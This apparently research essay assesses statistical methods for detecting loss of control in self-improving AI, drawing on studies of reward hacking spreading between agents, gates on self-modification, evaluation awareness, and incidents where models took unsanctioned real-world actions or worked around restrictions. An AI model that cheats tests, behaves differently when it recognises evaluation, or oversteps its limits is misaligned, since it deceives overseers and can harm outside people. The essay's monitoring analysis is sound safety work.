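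Successive models also differ more than a single network does between training steps. One training step changes the weights only slightly, so the network can return towards its earlier state after a disturbance, and a monitor can measure how quickly. A new model may have a different size, training data and reward scheme. If so, the size of its weights, the entropy of its internal activity and its commutator defect are not on the same scale as its predecessor's. Behaviour on a fixed set of prompts remains comparable, but choosing the prompts is again a problem.

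A developer could still apply the methods within each self-improvement cycle, while the new model is training, and if an alarm sounded, stop the run and return to an earlier saved copy. This would work best for a fault that appears abruptly during the run. If the new model starts from its predecessor's weights, an inherited fault is present from the first step and becomes part of the baseline. If it starts from scratch, it may absorb the fault gradually from data its predecessor generated, along with everything else it learns. Useful skills can also appear abruptly, so the developer would have to find out what caused each alarm, perhaps by checking which probe examples had begun to move together.

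Experiments on small networks could at least measure the false-alarm rates that the grokking studies lack. Each run took Truong and colleagues about five minutes on a single graphics processor, so the 299 unchanged runs needed to show that false alarms occur in fewer than 1% of runs would take about 26 hours. Some of Karlov and Kravatskiy's detectors failed when applied to a different small network, and applying the result to a frontier model would be a much bigger step, since Xu's largest network had about 1.5 million weights.

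## Experiments on agents that modify themselves

An AI agent can change its own behaviour without further training by keeping a record of its past actions and rewards and reading it before each new task. Experiments on such agents run for several rounds, and each round depends on the one before, as in self-improvement cycles.

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of learning can tip an agent from the behaviour its developers trained into it to whatever behaviour earns the most reward. They describe the change as a phase transition. If they are right, this is the kind of regime shift that early-warning methods are meant to anticipate.

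### Six measurements of tool use

Their main experiment used mathematics problems. For each problem, the agent could write and run Python code, which deducted 0.7 units from its score, or reason unaided, which deducted 0.2. A correct answer added 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The researchers trained a small Qwen3 model to use the tool with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that generates several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score best.

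The agent then received up to five easy problems, which it could solve without the tool, followed by a hard one. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout, and only the history it read grew longer. The percentages are consistent with the 157 hard problems listed in the paper's appendix.

| Easy problems solved first | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use on hard problems | 57.3% | 41.4% | 32.5% | 26.8% | 22.3% | 17.2% |
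| Problems with tool use, of 157 | 90 | 65 | 51 | 42 | 35 | 27 |
| Change in percentage points | – | −15.9 | −8.9 | −5.7 | −4.5 | −5.1 |
| Correct answers | 59.2% | 52.2% | 55.4% | 52.9% | 52.2% | 45.2% |

A system with a tipping point should change little at first and then quickly. Here the largest fall came after a single easy problem, and the later falls were much smaller. None of the three Qwen3 versions that Han and colleagues tested fell most between two and three easy problems, where they place the sharpest drop. The untrained model and a version trained by another method, DPO, both fell most between one and two.

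A constant proportional decline fits the series well. If each easy problem removed 21% of the remaining tool use, the values would be 57.3, 45.0, 35.4, 27.8, 21.9 and 17.2%. These are all within four points of the measured values, and the sampling error of each measurement is three to four points. The experiment does not show that the change would last, because the researchers did not follow the easy problems with a run of hard ones to see whether tool use recovered.

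The usual sliding-window method is almost useless with six points. A window of half the series holds three values, so each autocorrelation would come from two pairs. There are only four windows, and neighbouring windows share two of their three values. If the trend is left in, the standard deviation in successive windows falls from 12.6 to 7.4, 5.1 and 4.8 points, whereas a warning would be a rise. Removing the trend would leave little except sampling error. The series also has no quiet period before the decline in which a signal could have appeared.

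A CUSUM does much better because it can use the individual answers. Suppose it is set to detect a fall in tool use from a normal rate of 57.3% to 40%. Each answer without the tool then adds 0.34 to the score, and each answer with it subtracts 0.36. After the 157 answers that followed one easy problem, the score would be about 7.9. A threshold of 9.2 limits false alarms to at most one per 10,000 answers on average, and the score would reach it about a dozen answers into the next set.

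That calculation ignores harmless variation between rounds. If its standard deviation were five points, the monitor should count each round as one observation. A monitor allowed one false alarm per 100 rounds would still raise the alarm at the second round, when tool use had already fallen by more than two-fifths. The five-point figure is a guess, because the researchers report only one trained model of each kind and no comparison group that read a neutral history.

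### What tool use measures

An alarm would show that the agent had changed its strategy, which is weak evidence of misalignment. The agent was prompted to maximise its reward, and its history showed that using tools less worked. In the paper's example prompt, solving a hard olympiad problem earns 1.2 units. At that rate, the decline in the GRPO-trained model's tool use saved about 0.20 units per problem and lost about 0.17 through fewer correct answers, so its net reward rose slightly. At the 5.0 units given in the main text, the loss would have been 0.70, and the change would have lowered its net reward.

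Tool use is also a poor guide to the quality of the work. As the number of easy problems rose from one to four, tool use fell from 41.4% to 22.3%, while accuracy started and ended at 52.2%. In the untrained model, tool use fell from 45.2% to 24.8% over the whole experiment, and accuracy fell by only 4.5 points. Still, the result shows that a few lines of recent experience can override a trained habit, which a developer would miss if it tested its agents only with an empty history.

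### Groups that learn from one another

Han and colleagues also studied groups of eight agents over three rounds. Each agent decided whether to put its money into a shared pool. If enough agents invested, everyone's money grew by 20%. If too few did, the investors lost 20% and the others kept what they had. All the agents saw the group's choices before the next round.

The researchers call investing "collusion" and trained some models to avoid it. When success required four investors, 76.8% of the untrained agents invested in the first round, compared with 57.1% after DPO training and 35.7% after GRPO training. These percentages are consistent with 43, 32 and 20 of 56 decisions. After the first round, investment rose when success required two or four investors and fell, often almost to zero, when it required six or eight.

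Unlike the mathematics experiment, this game has a real tipping point. When success requires four investors, an agent that wants to maximise its expected capital should invest only if it thinks each of the others has more than about a 46% chance of investing. Below that level, agents hold back, which gives the others more reason to hold back, and investment reinforces itself in the same way above it.

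A group can cross this point by luck. If eight agents each invest independently with a probability of 35.7%, at least four will invest in 31% of groups, and their success will encourage the rest. In one GRPO-trained group, five agents invested in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Shifts that start by chance in the first round leave no time for a warning.

The label "collusion" also makes the result sound worse than it is. The prompt told agents to maximise their capital, and a successful investment harmed nobody in the game, so the agents were learning to cooperate. The effects of training did not always fade. In a separate six-round negotiation, a DPO-trained model rarely abandoned its assigned role, while the untrained model did so increasingly often.

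### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured behavior closer to misconduct in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, and was told not to write code to fit particular tests. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass instead of submitting correct code that failed it or stopping to report the problem.

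Most agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Of these, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of members' work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Cheating occurred in 30 of 68 single agents whose instructions included that sentence, but in only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without it.

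An accepted cheat in the record had a much larger effect on some models than on others.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Cheating carried over to new work within a conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the notes passed on little of the behaviour. Vaid did not test whether cheating would pass to a model trained on the agents' work, the route that matters most for self-improvement.

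To study larger groups, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents stayed honest, which left 191 live agents. On one problem, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

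### Signs before an outbreak

Contagion can in theory give advance warning. Suppose each cheat leads on average to *R* further cheats. As long as *R* is below 1, a chain started by one cheat contains an average of 1/(1 − *R*) cheats in total, which is two when *R* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. Chains get longer as *R* approaches 1, much as disturbances last longer near a tipping point.

This signal needs far less data than a series of successive models. If the number of copies per cheat follows a Poisson distribution, a monitor could distinguish an *R* of 0.5 from one of 0.9 after tracing the copies of about 24 cheats, with a 5% false-alarm risk and an 80% chance of detection. The monitor would have to recognise the cheats and know which agents had copied which.

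However, the warning appears only if *R* rises gradually. In these experiments, a single sentence or label immediately changed the agents' willingness to cheat, and earlier rounds would have shown no sign of the change. The outbreak in the networks also began in many places. By the first round after the planted cheat, at most six of the 191 live agents (about 3%) could have seen it, yet 11% cheated. Vaid found a likely reason in a separate experiment, where watching six honest teammates fail the faulty test raised cheating from zero to 14%.

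At the 11% rate, a CUSUM would have raised an alarm after about 90 submissions, which is less than half of one network's first round. This assumes that the normal rate is 2% and that the CUSUM is designed to detect a rise to 10%, with one false alarm per 10,000 submissions.

A quick alarm would help here because warnings worked better before the system had accepted a cheat. When one teammate had cheated and the record did not label the work as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated if no honest agent warned them. One warning reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

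A developer could also measure the agents' susceptibility directly by planting a cheat in a sealed test team at each self-improvement cycle and counting how many agents copy it. With 84 agents, the number in most of Vaid's conditions, the standard error of the share that copy is at most 5.5 percentage points. The developer could then detect an increase in susceptibility from one model to the next before a real outbreak.

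Rejecting cheats did not stop agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. A system that screens changes also has to keep rejected changes away from the agents that propose new ones.

### Testing each change before adopting it

Screening each change before adopting it can prevent a harmful shift instead of detecting it afterwards. In each round, a proposer suggests a changed version of the system, and a gate compares it with the current version. The gate's null hypothesis is that the change is not good enough, and it adopts the change only if the evidence against that hypothesis is strong. This avoids a difficulty with ordinary monitoring, where every planned change violates the null model.

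The simplest gate adopts any version with a higher test score. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, show that this can make an agent worse. In one run, a proposed change added an instruction for a programming agent to check its code against the first example before finishing. On 40 test problems, four scores improved, two worsened and 34 stayed the same. The average rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the gate adopted the change. On 300 other problems, the average fell from 75.1% to 67.0%.

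Reusing test problems makes such errors more likely. In a stress test, Gao and colleagues used the same 20 problems both to suggest changes and to judge them. After ten rounds, the score on those problems had risen by 24 points, but the score on new problems had fallen by two.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter gate in *Statistical Gödel Machines*. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The statistical method replaces the proof with a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the new version's expected score is no higher than the current version's, and the method limits the chance of ever adopting a version for which this is true.

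To do this, it divides a fixed error budget among all the attempts. With a total budget of 5%, attempt *k* can receive

5% / [*k*(*k* + 1)]

which is 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. However many attempts follow, these shares never add up to more than 5%. The chance of at least one false adoption cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances, so it also stays within 5%. If the gate measures evidence with e-values, it requires a value of 40 at the first attempt and 2,200 at the tenth.

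Gao and colleagues' own gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of adopted changes that are false. A change counts as false only if the score falls by at least a chosen tolerance, which they set at 10 percentage points. They set the permitted share of false changes at 30%. Dividing that 30% equally over 30 rounds gives each round 1%, which TRUST multiplies by one plus the number of changes it has already adopted. The required e-value is 100 before the first adoption, 50 after one and 25 after three. A language model can shift some of the 30% towards promising changes, and the limit holds even if it chooses badly.

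### The price in rejected improvements

Gao and colleagues compared several gates on two question-answering tasks and one programming task, using two language models. They ran each of the six combinations of task and model five times, with 30 rounds per run, and judged every adopted change on 300 problems that the gate had not used. PACE, an earlier method, tests each change separately at the 5% level. The Gödel-machine gate in the table uses a simple test based on Hoeffding's inequality. The values are averages over the six combinations.

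| Gate | Adopted changes that brought no improvement | Real improvements adopted | Final gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 45.6% | 51% | 23.6 points |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8% | 22.4 points |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 points |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14% | 24.8 points |

TRUST reduced false adoptions from 45.59% to 2.78%. These figures include every adopted change that brought no improvement, although TRUST's guarantee covers only losses of at least 10 points. TRUST also rejected about six out of seven real improvements, but its final gain was still slightly higher than that of the simplest gate because it kept almost everything it had gained.

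The standard errors imply that only two of TRUST's 30 runs contained a false adoption, so the 2.78% is imprecise. The task was also unusually favourable to strict gates. The starting system had obvious faults built in deliberately, such as an instruction to give the first title on the page as the answer, so a few large improvements were enough. PACE had even fewer false adoptions without a budget across rounds, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from requiring real evidence for each change.

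The Gödel-machine gate did badly because it had only 40 test problems per round. It needed a measured gain of about 32 points in the first round and 47 in the tenth, given Hoeffding's inequality and the error budget used in the comparison. Better tests and more data make the method workable. Wu and colleagues used 25,000 paired image tests per attempt to choose between versions of an image classifier. The gate adopted a version that raised accuracy on separate images from 65.4% to 77.4%, then rejected a successor that was no better in the test.

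In the simulations, the lifetime guarantee blocked many useful changes when improvements were small. In one setting, testing each change separately at the 5% level led to at least one false adoption in 3.95% of runs, and the lifetime budget reduced this to 0.15%. But it also reduced the number of improvements adopted per run from 1.30 to 0.32. Nearly all the false adoptions it prevented were of changes that had no effect, so the system lost three-quarters of its improvements and avoided almost no harm.

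### What a passing score can hide

These gates protect only what the score measures. In Vaid's experiments, an agent that cheated passed more of the visible tests than an honest one. Under a gate based on those tests, learning to cheat would have counted as an improvement, and more data would only have strengthened the evidence for that result. A developer would need a separate gate for rule-breaking, with tests whose answers the agents cannot exploit.

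An average can also hide a rare disaster, since a new version's expected score still rises if it solves 1% more tasks but deletes a database once in a million. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not limit catastrophic losses and cannot correct a badly chosen objective or a changed evaluator. They keep the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that no proposed change can alter. A developer whose AI writes most of its code would have to enforce that separation by other means.

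TRUST's tolerance also lets losses accumulate. A change that lowers the score by nine points does not count as false, so five such changes could lower it by 45 points without breaching the guarantee. Gao and colleagues derive a limit on the expected decline, but the limit includes the sum of all these tolerated losses. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on medical software in which statisticians studied the same gradual decline under the name "bio-creep".

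Removing the tolerance is not an easy solution. When Gao and colleagues set it to zero in one combination of task and model, TRUST adopted no changes. With a tolerance of 15 points, 58% of the adopted changes brought no improvement. A developer could keep the tolerance but compare each new model with a fixed early model as well as with its predecessor. If the tolerance allows rule-breaking to rise by half a percentage point per cycle, comparing each model only with its predecessor would allow an increase from 1% to 5.5% in nine cycles.

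*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves that a system can lose its guarantee of learning reliably from limited data if its modifications let it choose from ever more flexible models. The paper recommends limiting that flexibility as well as requiring a gain on test data.

### Why no automatic gate is always right

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate can be perfect, even with unlimited test data. A perfect gate would adopt every change that is an improvement and reject every change that is not. The proof applies to any gate that is a computer program and always reaches a decision.

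The proof constructs a program that contains a copy of the gate and can refer to its own code, which a classical theorem by Stephen Kleene makes possible. The program runs the gate on itself, then performs better than the current system if the gate rejects it and no better if the gate accepts it. The gate must either accept or reject the program, so its decision is wrong in both cases.

Making the gate random does not help. If a random gate is right at least two-thirds of the time on every candidate, another program could work through all the possible coin tosses and take the majority verdict. That program would be a perfect gate, which the proof rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to find a candidate that the gate misjudges, but such a candidate still exists.

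The statistical gates do not contradict this result, because they meet only one of the two demands. They limit false adoptions but will miss some improvements. Their measure of improvement is a higher average score under fixed test conditions, which a program can calculate. A model could still behave well in tests and differently after adoption, which is a milder version of the same problem. The theorem shows that no automatic gate can rule this out for every possible candidate, but it does not show that real models will behave this way.

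Moser and colleagues show that if each test has a time limit and the number of candidates is fixed, a gate can always find an improvement in the measured score when one is available. The troublesome program then fails because it cannot finish running the gate within the time limit. But the measured score can still rise while the true score falls. For example, a system might solve all ten of its tasks too slowly for the time limit, giving it a measured score of zero, and each update might then make it fast enough at one task but no longer able to solve another.

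| Updates adopted | Measured score | Tasks the system can really solve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every update passes the gate without deception or statistical error. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. Their theorems do not apply to a gate that includes a human reviewer, though a reviewer who sees only the measured score would approve the same five updates.

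## Records that frontier AI developers could supply

Monitoring real self-improvement cycles would have to rely on records that frontier developers, the companies training the most capable models, already keep. These records cover capability in the most detail, while those about loss of control are shorter and harder to compare.

### Scores, surveys and incident counts

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on a common scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI lists seven record scores between May 2024 and February 2025 by models without reasoning training (training to work through a problem at length before answering). The records came three weeks to three months apart. The record score rose by about seven points, but the uncertainty intervals for individual models were five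 to 13 points wide.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes it as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so outsiders cannot recalculate the scores. Anthropic's trend line for its own leading models was based on eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6.

Measures of research automation are newer. Anthropic has published the share of its research that Claude led in February and August 2026, but many other figures come from asking staff. The commenter wunan notes that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 gave a median self-reported speed-up of twofold among heavy users. By October 2026, estimates in informal staff polls were as high as 12-fold, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). A monitor should not combine such answers into a time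 series. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

When METR (2026) ran a controlled trial comparing developers working with and without AI, some avoided submitting tasks that they might have to do without it. As AI becomes more useful, such a trial increasingly leaves out the work where AI helps most.

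Developers report misbehaviour rates in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, but each card adds at most one value per test to a time series. In early 2026 METR also examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to a summary by URIBurner (2026), it analysed 44 misalignment incidents and found cheating in 16% of successes on hard tasks. These results are a useful baseline but provide only one point in time.

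Anthropic's risk assessments are another short record. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned autonomous actions "very low, but not fully negligible". A report on Opus 4.6 and a broader risk report followed in February 2026, and another broad report in August.

| Record | Comparable points | Interval | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
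| Public capability index | Many models, but few from any one developer | Weeks to months | Anyone |
| Anthropic's capability index | Eight leading models up to Opus 4.6, plus later ones | Weeks to months | Anthropic and, by agreement, METR; the public sees some scores |
| Share of research led by Claude | Two published dates | Six months | Anthropic; the public sees the totals |
| Misbehaviour rates in system cards | One per model, while the test stays the same | One release | Developers see the transcripts; the public sees the rates |
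| METR's review of four companies | One | None | METR and the companies; the public sees a report |
| Anthropic's misalignment verdicts | Four reports, with differing scope | Up to six months | Anyone, with redactions |

### A change of slope in October 2025

The capability index is the one record in which outside analysts have looked for a change point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster. The team spent eleven weeks with internal records and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR dated each unreleased model by the day most staff could use it. A series based on public release dates would have missed these models.

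Anthropic tests for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores before a chosen model and another to the scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. METR placed the break in October 2025 and estimated a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models gave a ratio of 1.4.

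A change of this size is much easier to detect than critical slowing down. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reports a later trend of about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before the break. Scores would exceed the old trend by 3.5 points after three months and seven after six. Suppose a model appeared every three months and scores were normally distributed around a known trend with a standard deviation of two points. The first model would add about 1.5 nats of evidence and the second about 6.1, so a CUSUM that allowed one false alarm per 100 models would raise the alarm at the second model, or at the third if the standard deviation were four points.

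Finding out what kind of change had occurred would take longer. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the trend of its eight earlier models, but Opus 4.7, released later, only one point above it. Half a year after the break, a single jump of about six points and a doubled slope would give nearly the same score. After a full year, scores would still be six points above the old trend with the jump, but 14 points above it with the doubled slope.

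Unreleased models therefore strongly influenced the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump but the internal ones rule it out. As new models entered the calculation over about six weeks, the estimate rose from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9. The three estimates are not independent, because each new estimate reuses most of the earlier data. A mixture of the two explanations is also possible, and dprkay finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits well.

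A break also doesn't show what caused it. Epoch AI found an earlier one in the public index, a 90% acceleration in April 2024, around the time reasoning models emerged. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models caused that acceleration and that Anthropic's showed none until late 2025. Each company's pace doubled once, so Anthropic may have benefited later from the same training method. METR guesses that AI assistance explains about 80% of the current acceleration, though it had no decisive evidence and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share.

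METR based its overall judgement on more than the index, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the redacted items. Anthropic told METR that the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. METR could say where the redactions affected its conclusions, but outsiders cannot rerun the full analysis with a different break date or null model.

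### Pace and control

The index covers only tasks with clear answers, and even an exact estimate of the acceleration would not show whether people were losing control. According to Bot Mutiny, METR was to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion. The check might have revealed more about the company's priorities, though still not about control.

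The faster models improve, the less time an alarm leaves to respond. If models improve twice as fast, they advance as much during a two-month investigation as they previously did in four months. To keep the same safety margin, a company must investigate faster or slow its development.

Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 had been low, but that they had plausibly crossed this threshold. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

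No test could show whether the true ratio was above or below two. Treating the interval around METR's later estimate of 1.9 as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true ratio exceeds two. A developer that acts only once its best estimate passes the threshold would often act too late. It could act once the chance that the true ratio has passed the threshold reaches, say, 20%, and accept more false alarms.

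From its work at the four companies, METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Repeating that assessment under fixed conditions would produce a series more relevant to control than the capability index, but at one assessment every few months, even ten points would take years.

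### Worn-out tests and changed safeguards

Tests other than Anthropic's cybersecurity tests have also become too easy to measure further progress. Opus 4.5 was already close to the maximum on all of Anthropic's tests of AI research skills, according to wunan. METR's time-horizon test, which estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, reached its upper limit of about two days of work in early 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

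A combined index reduces this problem because harder benchmarks can replace those that models have mastered. But the scale then depends on the overlap between old and new benchmarks and on the assumption about task difficulty. METR's range from 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much that assumption can matter. Misbehaviour tests rarely share a common scale, so replacing one can still make the series jump.

A change in safeguards can do the same. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models through simulated attacks on computer networks. It allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber operations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

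The instructions also influenced the result. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the instructions for some tasks mistakenly prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. In seven of ten runs with such instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route. AISI has since sensibly removed internet access from these tests. Future runs therefore cannot produce the same kind of incident, so a lower count would not show whether newer models are safer.

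Small samples also weaken the comparison between models. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other. The remaining five models took no such actions in 44 runs, or about nine runs each. A model as prone to these actions as Mythos 5 would have a 12% chance of completing nine runs without one.

### Models that recognise tests

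In follow-up experiments published in October 2026, Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models misbehaved far less than Mythos 5. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models had recognised the evaluation and become cautious, which would also explain the drop.

A simple formula shows how serious the ambiguity is. If a model recognises a fraction *a* of its tests, breaks rules at rate *q* in those and at rate *p* everywhere else, then

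measured rate = (1 − *a*)*p* + *aq*

Suppose an older model recognises 20% of tests, behaves perfectly in those and otherwise breaks rules 2% of the time. Its measured rate of rule-breaking is 1.6%. If its successor recognises 70% of tests and breaks rules 4% of the time in the rest, the measured rate is 1.2%. The developer would see an improvement even though the rate of rule-breaking outside recognised tests had doubled. Running more tests of the same kind would make the measured rate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

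The same effect can hide critical slowing down. When *a* is constant and *q* is zero, fluctuations in *p* are multiplied by 1 − *a* in the measured rate, so their variance is multiplied by (1 − *a*)². If recognition rises from 20% to 70%, the measured variance therefore falls by a factor of about seven. If recovery slowed enough at the same time to raise the autocorrelation φ from 0.5 to 0.9, the true variance would increase only about fourfold, so the measured variance would still fall. The autocorrelation would also be harder to detect, because random sampling error would make up more of the remaining variation.

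Methods built for lakes assume that measuring a system does not change it, but an AI model can respond to signs of a test. A developer that adopts only models with good scores may unintentionally select for that ability. Each round of such selection makes test results a poorer guide to behavior in ordinary use. A sequential test can then stay within its false-alarm limit but miss a change in ordinary use, because the measured rate has not risen.

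Recognising a simulation does not always make a model's behaviour look better. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the July incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. In such cases *q* may be higher than *p*, so a developer cannot just add a fixed correction to its test results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

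Records of real use avoid some of these problems, but the developer still needs to see what its models are doing. AISI's pre-deployment tests suggest that seeing this is also getting harder, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) says that several properties monitors rely on are weakening.

### Incidents that come to light late

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some on US government sites, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it.

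Another incident took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude had entered real outside systems, but missed some transcripts from runs with internet access. In August, while preparing files for METR, staff found a fourth incident, from January. An analyst who dated incidents by disclosure would have placed it in September.

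Such delays make recent months look safer than they were. Suppose ten incidents occur every month, and 30% are discovered within one month, 50% within two and 90% within seven. Today's records would include about three incidents from the latest month, five from the month before and nine from the month that began seven months ago. The rate would seem to be falling although it was constant. Even if incidents doubled to 20 in the latest month, the records would include only about six of them, fewer than the nine from the earliest of these months.

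A developer can correct for this by dividing each month's count by the share of incidents it expects to have found. If it knows of three incidents and expects to have found 30%, it estimates a total of ten. But the random error in a count of three is about 1.7, and the division raises it to nearly six. The estimate is therefore least reliable for the most recent months, when the expected share is smallest. That share also depends on how hard the developer searches. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic extended its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no further cases of similar severity, but later incidents may surface faster simply because the company now searches harder.

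A monitor should record when each incident happened, when it was detected and when the developer disclosed it, along with how many transcripts were searched and how. Without these records, a change-point test could raise an alarm because the search improved, or fail to raise one because recent incidents have not yet been detected or disclosed.

### A low-risk verdict and the power to contradict it

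In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, though it noted that the evidence could still plausibly support a rating of very low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two possibilities among the limits of its analysis: capabilities and propensities may change suddenly with scale, and models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Either could make a forecast based on earlier models wrong.

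Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's external assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought, based on examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

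Their most important doubt for a warning system was about statistical power, or whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If the methods indicated low risk 95% of the time when the risk was low and 80% of the time when it was high, a reassuring result should lower a 10% prior probability of high risk only to 8.6%. Repeating the same review would add even less, because it would probably miss the same things.

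METR based this light review only on Anthropic's internal report, without the access to company data it had for the November assessment. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. The reason given for low risk can also stop applying. If risk is low because capability is limited, faster capability growth is grounds for a new assessment even when no misbehaviour rate has changed.

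A developer could measure how well its methods detect faults by planting known ones. It might train several small models to sabotage work under particular conditions, mix them with ordinary models, and ask reviewers to rate each model's risk without knowing which is which. If the reviewers rated most of the sabotaging models as low risk, the same rating for a real model would be little evidence that it was safe. If they caught most of them, that would be weaker evidence that the methods work on real models, since planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise in training.

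### Warning levels based on judgement

The Institute for Security and Technology, whose definition of loss of control appears at the start, uses observable indicators to set warning levels in a report by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. The report relies on expert judgement to connect the indicators to the levels, and does not use a statistical model to estimate the probability of a shift.

Judgement suits rare and serious events. One confirmed attempt by a model to tamper with its successor's training data could justify a higher warning level at once, whereas a CUSUM that counts rule-breaks would give it the same weight as a minor one and signal only after many more. Judgement can also take account of a changed test, a missing safeguard or a delayed report, which a simple count would miss. It doesn't need a long data series, which is a considerable advantage because most of the available series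 have fewer than ten points.

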